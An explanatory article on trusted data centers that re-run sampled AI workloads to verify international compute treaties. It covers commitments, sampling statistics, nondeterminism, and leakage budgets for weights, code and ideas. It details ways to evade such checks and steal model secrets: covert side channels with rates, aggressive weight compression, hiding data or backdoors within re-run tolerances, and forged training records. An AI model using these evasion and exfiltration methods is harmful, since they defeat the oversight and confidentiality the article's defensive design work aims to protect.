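# Secure trusted data centers for checking AI workloads: preventing leaks between parties that distrust each other

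## Why AI workloads would be re-run at a site both sides trust

A trusted data center for AI verification is a facility that can re-run part of one party's past computing work under conditions that a second party, which distrusts the first, accepts as a fair test. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such sites since 2023 as a way to check whether states or companies are keeping to agreements on AI development. The site would take in some of the first party's most closely held information, re-run a small sample of the work, and release a result in a form both parties had agreed on in advance, ideally only pass or fail.

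Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which a US executive order once required developers to report. Each state owns data centers full of AI chips and must show the other what those chips did. The state whose chips are being examined is the prover, and the state examining them is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. In a two-sided treaty, each state is both prover and verifier. A workload is any job the chips perform, such as a stretch of training or answering a user's request. Training produces model weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights and the code can run the model.

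Such an agreement became a political question in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported in its coverage of a letter on slowing AI that laboratories wanted government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown, since no company can credibly slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman echoed the call, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). By then, AI was at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei's plan also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

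### The limits of outside observation

The verifier would prefer to check the cap without seeing the prover's secrets. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) sort the available methods by the access they need, from observation at a distance to inspections and special hardware. Observation at a distance reveals little about what chips are doing. Satellites can spot a large building going up, but Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Shavit (*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 2023) pointed out that even at a known AI data center, training a useful model and training a dangerous one require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

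Testing the prover's public AI products is also not enough to check its workloads. According to Baker and colleagues, a state can run models it never releases, it may recognize the inspector's test questions and give special answers, and inspectors cannot tell from a product's behavior how it was trained.

A prover with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each capable of at most about 10^15 operations a second, could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days and about 7.8 × 10^26 in a 90-day quarter. To rule out one forbidden run of 10^26 operations within the quarter, the verifier must account for at least about 87 percent of the chips' capacity. Ruling out a run spread over several quarters would require accounting for an even larger share.

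Power meters fall well short of this. Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total work, but the energy per operation depends on number formats, voltages and data that the prover controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this effect on NVIDIA A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. If that share carried over to the 100,000 chips of the example, it would leave room for three forbidden runs. Under the tightest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which include letting the verifier re-execute the declared work, the hidden share falls to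 0.059, or less than half of one forbidden run. All these figures assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

The prover's own logs cannot confirm it either, because the prover controls the chips that write them. Inspectors could read the code as it runs. Scher and Thiergart observe that this needs little new technology, and that it shows how access can make up for immature tools. But it would also expose the prover's most valuable secrets to a rival's staff.

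### What a re-run adds

Re-running a workload can check what the power meter cannot. The prover records each workload in enough detail to repeat it: the code, the data in its original order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during the run. It gives the verifier a commitment to that record, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. The hash does not disclose the data, but finding different data with the same hash is infeasible in practice, so the prover cannot later substitute a more innocent-looking record. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system in which the verifier holds only commitments and the prover stores the readable originals until the verifier challenges a random sample of them. The trusted site then re-runs the sampled pieces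 and compares the results with the record.

Each confirmed workload goes into what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the prover adds up the chip time that it can show went to permitted work and argues that too little remains for a violation. This sum is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations on paper may take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice, and a cheat could hide forbidden work inside that difference. A re-run also can't find chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat secret data centers, and undeclared work inside known ones, as separate problems that need their own methods.

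Once the site has the full record inside, it can test properties that no outside sensor could detect, such as the model's design, the content of its training data or its score on a test for dangerous abilities. This matters because a treaty may well do more than cap size. Cankaya lists possible rules on which models a state may deploy and for which purposes, and expects aggregate figures such as total training compute to give little evidence of compliance with these rules.

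If an agreement only caps the size of training runs, slowing the connections between groups of chips is a serious alternative to re-running workloads. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod could answer text requests efficiently but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. They judge the approach feasible in under a year with existing technology, and inspectors would see no code. However, better methods for training across slow connections could defeat it, and limits strict enough to work might also block permitted uses with heavy traffic, such as images and video. The case for a trusted site is therefore strongest where an agreement regulates the content of AI work, or where the parties expect large training runs across slow connections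 to become practical.

### From ownership disputes to treaties

The technique has a commercial origin. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to let a developer prove that it had trained a model whose ownership someone disputed, and to let a company that outsources training check that its contractors had done the work. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, in which each step calculates new weights from the old ones and a small batch of data:

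W_i = W_(i−1) − η · ∇L

W_i denotes the weights after step i, η the step size, and ∇L the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest. Anyone with the earlier weights and the batch can recalculate the later weights. Jia and colleagues therefore had the trainer save the weights at intervals, along with the order of the batches. A verifier repeats the training between some of these saves and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. They cannot match exactly because hardware and software introduce small random differences.

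Jia and colleagues also argued that forging such a record by running gradient descent backward takes at least as much work as training. Their argument covers only that method, and later researchers found other forgeries that passed the original check. Shavit, surveying the field in 2023, described all the existing schemes as heuristic, without proof of security.

Secrecy hardly arises in the 2021 setting, because the verifier is assumed to be honest and trusted, such as a legal body resolving a dispute or the owner of the model. Shavit extended the idea to governments that check companies and states that check each other, which changed the problem in two ways. First, a forger in an ownership dispute wants to save effort, whereas a state concealing a forbidden run might willingly use twice as much computation as the original run to produce a convincing false record. Second, the verifier is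 now someone who must not see the data.

Repeating every run in full would take as much computing as all the original training combined, so Shavit kept the sampling and added a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both parties trust, with no connection to outside networks and only enough capacity for short stretches of training. The prover would first hand over hashes and later reveal the matching data inside the cluster, which would report whether the checks had succeeded. Shavit conceded that keeping such clusters compatible with the prover's training systems could be quite difficult. How the two parties would come to trust the same chips remained largely unresolved. Shavit suggested that chip designers adopt open-source security components so that a suspicious verifier could examine the designs, but treated the full problem of supply-chain tampering as a global issue beyond the paper's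 scope.

### The requirement that nothing leaks

Scher and Thiergart, writing at MIRI in November 2024, define a mutually trusted data center as one that all parties are confident will not leak sensitive information about the workloads it repeats. They assume opponents with the resources of a state. In principle, a re-run might reveal only the verdict, but in practice the necessary confidence "could require new AI hardware or very strict security measures". They compare the sensitivity of the code and weights, in some futures where states would want verification, to that of the locations of nuclear weapons. A government that sees its models this way will not send them to a site unless it trusts the building and the machines as well as the protocol.

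Scher and Thiergart expected that data center operators could start keeping suitable records of their workloads within a year. They estimated that partial re-running would take 1 to 5 years to design and implement, and a mutually trusted data center 1 to 6 years. Counted from November 2024, the upper ends fall in late 2029 and late 2030. The estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. The ranges are best read as a rough indication of how much engineering remained to be done in 2024.

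Baker and colleagues said in 2025 that building small clusters that both parties can physically secure was still an open challenge. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) called for a "mutually verified data center" and judged verification possible within a few years, given a serious effort. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system for recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Such a pilot can show that the recomputation works, but one firm cannot resolve by engineering alone whether a rival state would let its model weights near the rack.

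### Secrecy for one side, a correct answer for the other

The difficulty is that the two parties need different things from the same machines. The prover needs secrecy, so nothing except the verdict may leave the site. The verifier needs correctness, so the site may report a pass only if the declared work happened and complied with the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describes evidence of compliance and confidentiality as competing requirements.

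The two states have to decide who supplies the chips. If the verifier does, the prover has to worry about a hidden memory that stores a copy of the weights, or a hidden transmitter that sends them out. Chips supplied by the prover could be built to produce a matching result whatever work the prover actually did. Buying from a third country doesn't solve the problem, because either state may have already compromised the manufacturer. Cankaya adopts the strict rule that each party should distrust any information-processing chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspection. Existing chips offer confidential computing, a set of features meant to hide data even from whoever operates the machine, but those features help only a party that already trusts the chip.

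Baker and colleagues propose splitting control of the site according to what each side needs. The verifier would provide, secure and operate the chips, because it relies on their results. The prover would supervise their use and restrict everything that leaves the site, because it needs them not to leak its information. The prover then does not have to trust the chips, as long as it can contain them. But the containment has to hold against hardware that a hostile state may have designed specifically to get past it. Other designs drop the shared chips and have each side check the other's machines.

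Both states have some reason to be reasonable, because each is the verifier of its rival's workloads and the prover of its own, and will probably have to accept at home any device or access it demands abroad. Cankaya assumes that both parties also want to stay covert, so even a modest chance of detection can deter an attempt if the penalty is large enough.

However, deterrence protects the verifier better than the prover. If a check falsely passes, the verifier can draw another sample next month, and a prover that cheats repeatedly has to avoid detection every time. But if the prover's weights leak, no later inspection can undo it.

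## What could leak from the site, by which routes and how fast

The harm a leak can do depends on its speed and the size of the secret. Both can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. The weights of a large model take up trillions of bits, while a valuable training method may take up a few thousand. A leak that would take millions of years to transmit the weights could transmit the method within a day.

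### The secrets and their sizes

The largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters in mid-2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. A thief with enough chips can run the stolen model immediately, without doing any research.

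Training code, the model's architecture and the ideas behind them are much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that draws on 20 experts, describes insights ranging from a trick that fits in a few sentences to a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. Such insights are very valuable, because better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. A rival state in an AI treaty probably has all three.

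Training data is larger than weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data of the Qwen2 models at 7 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 10^14 bits at 16 bits per token. But much of a typical training set comes from the public web, and the rules for filtering and mixing it may fit on a page. Even smaller pieces of user data are sensitive. A medical question of 500 characters takes up 4,000 bits, and its author may want it kept private for life.

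The verifier has secrets at the site too. Scher and Thiergart require model testing to be secure for both parties, and a prover that learned the questions in a test for dangerous abilities could train its model to pass. A thousand questions of 500 characters each come to 4 million bits, though a hint about their subject would take far fewer. The site therefore has to limit what reaches the prover as well as what reaches the verifier.

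### The routes out

The verdict is the one route that the site can't close, because it has to leave. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit. Someone who controls the site's chips could use that full bit every time by ignoring the real results and spelling out a secret through successive verdicts. If the verifier supplies the chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, the prover has to allow for a hidden function that does this.

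Verdicts can also leak information through their timing and order. If a verdict may appear at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, its timing can carry up to 10 bits, ten times as much as the one-bit verdict itself. If the site may release 10,000 labeled verdicts in any order, the order alone can carry about 118,000 bits. Even if nobody has tampered with the machine, outsiders who can see how long a re-run took learn something about the model's size, because bigger models take longer.

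A crash, a missing verdict or a request for a spare part adds a third possible outcome to each check, which raises the amount it can leak from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. Error messages can leak far more, since 1,000 characters of diagnostic text hold up to 8,000 bits. A hidden function could trigger such faults deliberately, and they would be hard to distinguish from accidental ones because large computers often fail. The two states will also need a procedure for disputed failures, which will probably show inspectors more at each stage. A verifier might learn far more from a dispute than from any verdict if it could cause a false failure in the workload it most wanted to see.

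Network links have much greater capacity. An AI service must send text to its users, and a thief who controls the servers can hide data in the choice of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated that a one-terabyte model could leave a busy service this way in about a day, and that comparing the answers with those the model should have given would stretch the theft to more than 200 days. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that a careful thief could still send a few hundredths of a bit per token from some models without detection over 250 responses. They conclude that limiting a thief to such rates may slow the theft of weights enough but does not stop the theft of small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 4,000-bit training method would fit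 in about 130,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

A trusted site serves no customers, so it can avoid this problem by releasing no model text at all. This would also prevent rivals from learning from a model's ordinary answers, which they can do even when the answers contain no hidden message. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence that Chinese companies had systematically extracted capabilities from American models, as the policy institute IAPS notes in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

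Encrypting a link hides the content of messages but leaves their size and timing visible. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reproduces a study that tested random padding, token batching and packet injection as defenses for AI services. Each made side-channel attacks less effective, but none gave complete protection. Links meant only for incoming data can leak too, because most of them also send acknowledgments back.

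Data can also leak through side channels, which are unintended physical routes such as radio emissions, sound and power draw. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects the rates that researchers have reached. They sent 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimeters of concrete using the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips, and 17 million bits a second through 6 centimeters of steel using ultrasound. The steel experiment needed purpose-built transmitters, which someone would have to hide at the site. Other channels need only software. One team sent 1,000 bits a second along a power line by varying a processor's power use. Another used low-frequency magnetic fields to send 40 bits a second through a metal cage built to block radio waves.

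All these channels obey the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest possible rate C in bits per second:

C = B · log2(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. A 10-kilohertz band in which signal and noise are equally strong carries at most 10,000 bits a second. Shielding reduces S and jamming raises N, but neither brings C to zero, so the site's designer has to decide how much leakage to accept.

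People carry few bits out, but they can choose the valuable ones. An engineer who glimpses a settings file may remember the three numbers that matter. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and drawing out secrets in conversation, as the most serious threat to insights. The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, compared with 38 ways to steal weights in the earlier RAND study behind Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Most of the six additions concern things that people say, see or remember.

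Removed equipment can carry the most data, since a pocket-sized drive can hold the entire terabyte. A single failed drive sent back under warranty could expose all the prover's secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even encrypted copies are a risk, because a thief can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. This matters more for personal data than for weights that will be obsolete in two years.

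### Setting a leakage budget

A leakage budget is the highest total rate at which information may leave the site. To set one, the designer needs the size S of a secret in bits and the time L for which it stays valuable. The combined rate R of all the routes must satisfy

R < S / L

for every secret on the list. R should be the most that the routes could carry if an opponent controlled the machines, because the rate in honest use says little about an attack.

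One missed side channel can matter far more than the number of verdicts the site issues. Suppose the site issues 10,000 pass-or-fail verdicts a day and nothing else gets out. The verdicts carry at most 10^4 bits a day, so copying all trillion weights would take 8 × 10^8 days, or about two million years. If the site also has an unnoticed channel of one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 93 days.

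Code and training methods could leak much faster. A 100-kilobyte source file is 8 × 10^5 bits and would take 80 days to leak through the verdicts. A training method described in 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, would take about ten hours.

If both the weights and the method stay valuable for two years, the site's operators can tolerate a leak of about 127,000 bits a second for the weights, but only about 5 bits a day for the method. A cap on output therefore protects weights very well, code poorly and ideas hardly at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise observe that insights have no natural "size defense". Participants in their workshop thought that a breakthrough as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak in an overheard phone call.

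This affects how far a site can rely on MIRI's advice to tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits per second because eliminating them would cost much more. The advice concerns a prover trying to smuggle the results of forbidden work out of its own data center, and leaks that slow are of little use for that. At a trusted site, however, 5,000 bits per second would carry out the 100-kilobyte file in under three minutes.

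### Compressed copies, partial copies and adaptive questions

A thief does not need a perfect copy of the weights. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, but a thief can compress much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data. The model lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than chance, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

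Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction from the usual 16 bits. The evidence is weaker here because they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the restored model worked. Even so, 0.1 bits per weight is a sensible worst case for a budget.

At 0.1 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model shrinks to 10^11 bits, and copying it through the verdicts would still take about 27,000 years. On faster routes, compression can cut the time from years to days. MIRI calculates that copying out 70 billion 8-bit weights at 5,000 bits a second would take more than three years. At 0.1 bits per weight, it would take 16 days.

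The table gives the time needed to carry out each secret. The side-channel rates are those MIRI reports.

| Route | Trillion weights, 8 bits each | Same weights, 0.1 bits each | 100-kilobyte file | 500-character idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 verdicts a day | 2.2 million years | 27,000 years | 80 days | 10 hours |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, 40 bits/s | 6,300 years | 79 years | 5.6 hours | 100 seconds |
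| Power line, software only, 1,000 bits/s | 250 years | 3.2 years | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Radio through concrete, 100,000 bits/s | 2.5 years | 12 days | 8 seconds | under a second |
| Unnoticed channel, 1 million bits/s | 93 days | 28 hours | under a second | under a second |
| Ultrasound through steel, 17 million bits/s | 5 days | 1.6 hours | under a second | under a second |

Compression also makes a thief harder to catch. Brown and colleagues model the chance of finishing a theft undetected as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection per day and T is the number of days needed. If p is 1 percent, a thief using the one-megabit channel has a 39 percent chance of getting the full 8-bit copy out. Compressing the copy to 1.15 bits per weight cuts the time to 13 days and raises the chance to 87 percent. Source code typically compresses to about a quarter of its size, which would cut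 the 80 days for the file to about 20.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, which is reasonable because a network with most of its layers missing doesn't work. But a part can be enough if the thief already has the rest. Developers often adapt a public model by training a small add-on, and an add-on of 10 million weights takes up only 8 × 10^7 bits. It would take 22 years to leak through the verdicts but 80 seconds through the one-megabit channel. Code is different because even a fragment may be valuable by itself.

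The cap also holds for adaptive questioning, where each question depends on the previous answers, because n yes-or-no answers have only 2^n possible outcomes and so carry at most n bits. But adaptive questioning lets the questioner use those bits to learn the most valuable facts. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility among a million, which is enough to find a training setting that a rival spent months searching for. A verifier that could write new compliance tests every day could ask such questions openly, without a hidden function in any chip. The prover could likewise submit slightly different models and learn from the verdicts what the secret tests check.

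Information leaks much more easily when the site's answers contain more than a verdict. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers recovered the exact final layer of a deployed model by querying it.

### Making the budget smaller

The easiest measure is to give the output a fixed format. If the site releases every verdict as one bit, in a set order and at a set time, the timing and order carry no information. Scores and explanations should stay inside the site, since even a score with 10,000 possible values can carry about 13 bits. Faults need a fixed format too. For example, the site could report every crash as a fail.

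Quotas limit the number of answers. To prevent adaptive questioning, they should apply to each workload and each kind of test as well as to the daily total, and both parties should approve the tests before the verifier knows which workloads it will sample. The site could also combine the day's 10,000 checks into one verdict. The 100-kilobyte file would then take about 2,200 years to leak, and the 500-character idea 11 years. But a single failure, perhaps from a faulty memory chip, would spoil the whole day's result without showing which workload caused it.

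Knowing the expected answer limits leaks more than any quota does, and it burdens the verifier little. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies this principle to the outputs of a monitored data center. The better a permitted computation predicts an output, the less hidden information the output can carry. The same logic can protect the prover at a trusted site, because an honest prover expects its workloads to pass. If a hidden function used the verdicts to send random-looking data, about half of the verdicts would be failures, and the prover would notice immediately.

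Suppose the parties agree to halt the site if more than 5 of the day's 10,000 verdicts are unexplained failures. The thief can then choose only which verdicts to falsify, up to 5 a day. There are about 8 × 10^17 ways to choose 5 or fewer verdicts out of 10,000, so the choice carries about 60 bits. This reduces the amount the thief can leak in a day from 10,000 bits to about 60. At that rate, the file would take about 37 years to leak and the short idea 67 days. The limit works only if the prover sees each verdict before the verifier does and can hold back the batch.

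However, the prover can predict a verdict only if it knows the test, and some of the verifier's tests work only if they stay secret. Each verdict on a secret test can therefore still leak up to one bit, so the parties would have to limit the number of these verdicts. Ten a day would bring the total to about 70 bits.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how sensitive a truthful verdict is. A state may very much want to hide a single fail on a test for weapons-related abilities, and no output format can disguise that result. The prover has to accept that disclosure when it agrees to the test. Verdicts can leak other information at no more than 70 bits a day, which the magnetic channel in the table would carry in two seconds. Once the parties have limited the verdicts this tightly, the prover's secrecy depends mainly on the building, the staff and the equipment that leaves the site.

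## Re-running a workload, from sealed record to verdict

Before passing a workload, the trusted site has to confirm that the prover has brought the record it committed to, that repeating the recorded work gives the recorded result, and that the work complied with the rules. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed and tested many of the checks for the procedure that Shavit had sketched. It assumed that the verifier would keep the data secret, and left confidentiality to later work.

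### The procedure in order

1. While the work runs, the prover saves a record complete enough to repeat it. For training, this means the code, software versions, settings, random seeds, data in order of use, and regular checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume training from that point. For a model answering users, it means the requests, the answers, the model version and details of how the chips grouped the requests.
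2. At fixed intervals, the prover sends the verifier commitments to the new entries and keeps the originals.
3. The parties draw a random sample of the committed entries.
4. The prover brings the originals of those entries into the trusted site.
5. The site hashes each original and fails it if the hash differs from the commitment.
6. The site repeats the work, for example by training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the record.
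7. The site tests the entry against the rules, such as a ban on certain training data.
8. The site releases the verdict in the agreed format and wipes its memory.

The prover has to commit to its records before the sample is drawn, because otherwise it could prepare honest records for the sampled entries alone. The verifier should not choose the entries freely either, because it could keep asking for the ones most likely to expose the prover's methods. In a joint draw, each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample. A missing entry has to count as a failure, because otherwise the prover could discard the records it could not defend. Shavit likewise treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

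The commitments can be very small. The prover hashes its entries, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, commits the prover to 50,000 entries with a single 32-byte value. The prover can then show that any one entry belongs to the tree by supplying 16 other hashes. Choi and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree so that the prover reveals only the data it needs to.

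Plain hashes are risky for data that the verifier can guess. If the verifier had a hash of every training document, it could hash any public document and check for a match to see whether the prover had used it. It could test likely settings in the same way. To prevent this, the prover can add a secret random string to each entry before hashing it, and reveal the string only inside the site.

To check the final wipe, the parties can adapt a test that Baker and colleagues describe for the prover's own data centers. They fill the machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for old weights, and confirm that the machine can return all of that data. The test can't reach hidden memory.

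A prover can also commit on time to a false record. Network taps that create commitments directly from a data center's traffic would make this harder, but the re-run still has to catch most false records.

### How many entries to check

Suppose that a fraction p of the entries is false, and that the site recognizes a false entry whenever it re-runs one. A random draw picks a true entry with probability 1 − p, so n draws all pick true entries with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

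P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula holds as long as the sample is a small part of all the entries. It does not include the total number of entries, so the number of checks does not double when a prover doubles its computing.

| Entries checked | 10% false | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
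| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If 3,000 checks all pass, the verifier can conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the entries are false. In general, if n checks all pass, the upper limit on the fraction of false entries is about 3/n at the same confidence level.

The sample size depends on how large a violation the agreement is meant to catch. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a forbidden run of 10^26 operations would use at least 12.9 percent of a quarter's chip time, and the prover would have to cover that time with false entries. If each entry represents the same amount of chip time, 22 random checks would catch the violation with 95 percent probability. Rules on content need far larger samples, because a prover could train on banned data for a very small part of a run.

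The formula also assumes that re-running a false entry always detects it. If a re-run detects it only with probability q, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − pq)^n. If a forgery always passes the re-run, q is zero and increasing the sample size doesn't help.

### Chips and storage

Suppose an agreement permits a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations as long as the data meets certain rules. The prover divides the run into 50,000 segments of 10^22 operations each, and the site re-runs 300 of them. That takes 3 × 10^24 operations, or 0.6 percent of the original run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's maximum and realistic for training, a site with 1,000 chips would need about 87 days.

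The easiest way to speed this up is to save checkpoints more often. With ten times as many segments, each is a tenth as long, so 300 checks take just under nine days. The chance of detection stays the same if the same share of the segments is false.

But more checkpoints need more storage. Common training methods keep two running averages for each weight. If the prover stores these and the weight itself at 32 bits each, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up about 12 terabytes. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, storing 50,000 checkpoints would cost about $27 million, compared with about $690 million for the run's chip time. Storing 500,000 would cost about $270 million.

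If training repeats exactly, the prover can save storage by committing to a hash of every checkpoint but keeping only every tenth one in full. When the draw picks a checkpoint that wasn't kept, the prover regenerates it from the last full copy, and the result has to match the hash. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this kind of record, hashing its state after every step and keeping a full checkpoint every 100 steps. The hashing took about six seconds a step and cut training speed by 22 percent, mainly because they did it on the host computers. They expect hashing on the AI chips to nearly eliminate the slowdown.

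The site also has to load the 300 starting checkpoints, which total 3.6 petabytes and would take about 80 hours to transfer over a link of 100 gigabits a second.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' requests adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing them, but the requests are sensitive. To limit the privacy risk, a prover could delete them after a few days, or large customers could keep their own logs. The verifier could also use the requests' hashes to pick a sample soon after the work, so that the prover has to keep only that sample. However, Baker and colleagues point out that keeping records longer would let inspectors apply better tests to them later, which might deter a prover that can beat only today's tests.

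### Why honest re-runs give different results

An honest re-run can give a different result because computers round numbers as they add, which makes the sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the chip model, the software and the number of chips sharing the work.

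A model's output also depends on the batch, the group of requests that a chip processes together. Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that changing batch sizes were the main reason language models gave different answers to the same question even with random sampling turned off, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts. A busy service constantly forms new batches, so a site that re-runs one request alone may get slightly different numbers from the original run.

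Early schemes accepted any recomputed checkpoint within a fixed distance of the recorded one, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes. Choi and colleagues scale this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment:

E = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_(i−1)‖ + ‖W_i − W_(i−1)‖)

W_(i−1) is the starting checkpoint, W_i is the recorded result and Ŵ_i is the result of the re-run. The segment passes if E is below a tolerance ε. A low ε fails honest provers whose machines behave unusually, but raising it lets more forgeries pass. After a failure, two rival states would have strong reasons to dispute the choice of ε.

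A loose tolerance also leaves room for hidden data. If the last bit of each weight can vary freely, a checkpoint with a trillion weights can hide 125 gigabytes, enough to carry the results of forbidden work out of a monitored data center. Small changes to the weights can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such changes. Cankaya (2026) adds in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a prover could change its software or slip extra work into a batch and blame the different results on rounding.

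### Exact replay

If the re-run matches the original bit for bit, the parties can compare hashes instead of setting a tolerance. Research in 2025 and 2026 made exact matches practical for running models. It also made them possible, but still expensive, for training models on one kind of chip and checking them on another.

Cankaya tested unmodified software for running language models on several types of NVIDIA chip. Repeated runs with the same type of chip, software, model format and division of work gave identical results, even on different physical cards, except when parallel units added to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Among the models tested, the problem was unavoidable only for Kimi-K2-Thinking. To allow exact replay, the prover has to record the chip model, the exact weights, how the chips shared the work, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only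 the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

Some systems are less repeatable. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs did not match word for word. At that rate, a sample of 300 honest entries would produce about 60 mismatches. The parties therefore have to test each software setup for repeatability before they rely on it.

Software can also remove the effect of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab got identical results from 1,000 runs this way, but with a substantial loss of speed. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20 percent, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts it at 61.5 percent. According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in April 2026 that similar software for its V4 model slowed the model very little. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of every batch, so a request gives identical raw outputs whatever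 other requests run beside it.

Removing the effect of the batch, however, also removes a way for a verifier to detect undeclared work. When results depend on batch size, an undeclared job in the batch can change the rounding of the declared ones, which an exact re-run will expose. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on batch size. But this signal is unreliable, so an agreement shouldn't rely on it alone to reveal hidden work. In Cankaya's tests, batch size had no effect on how models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the content of the other requests never made a difference.

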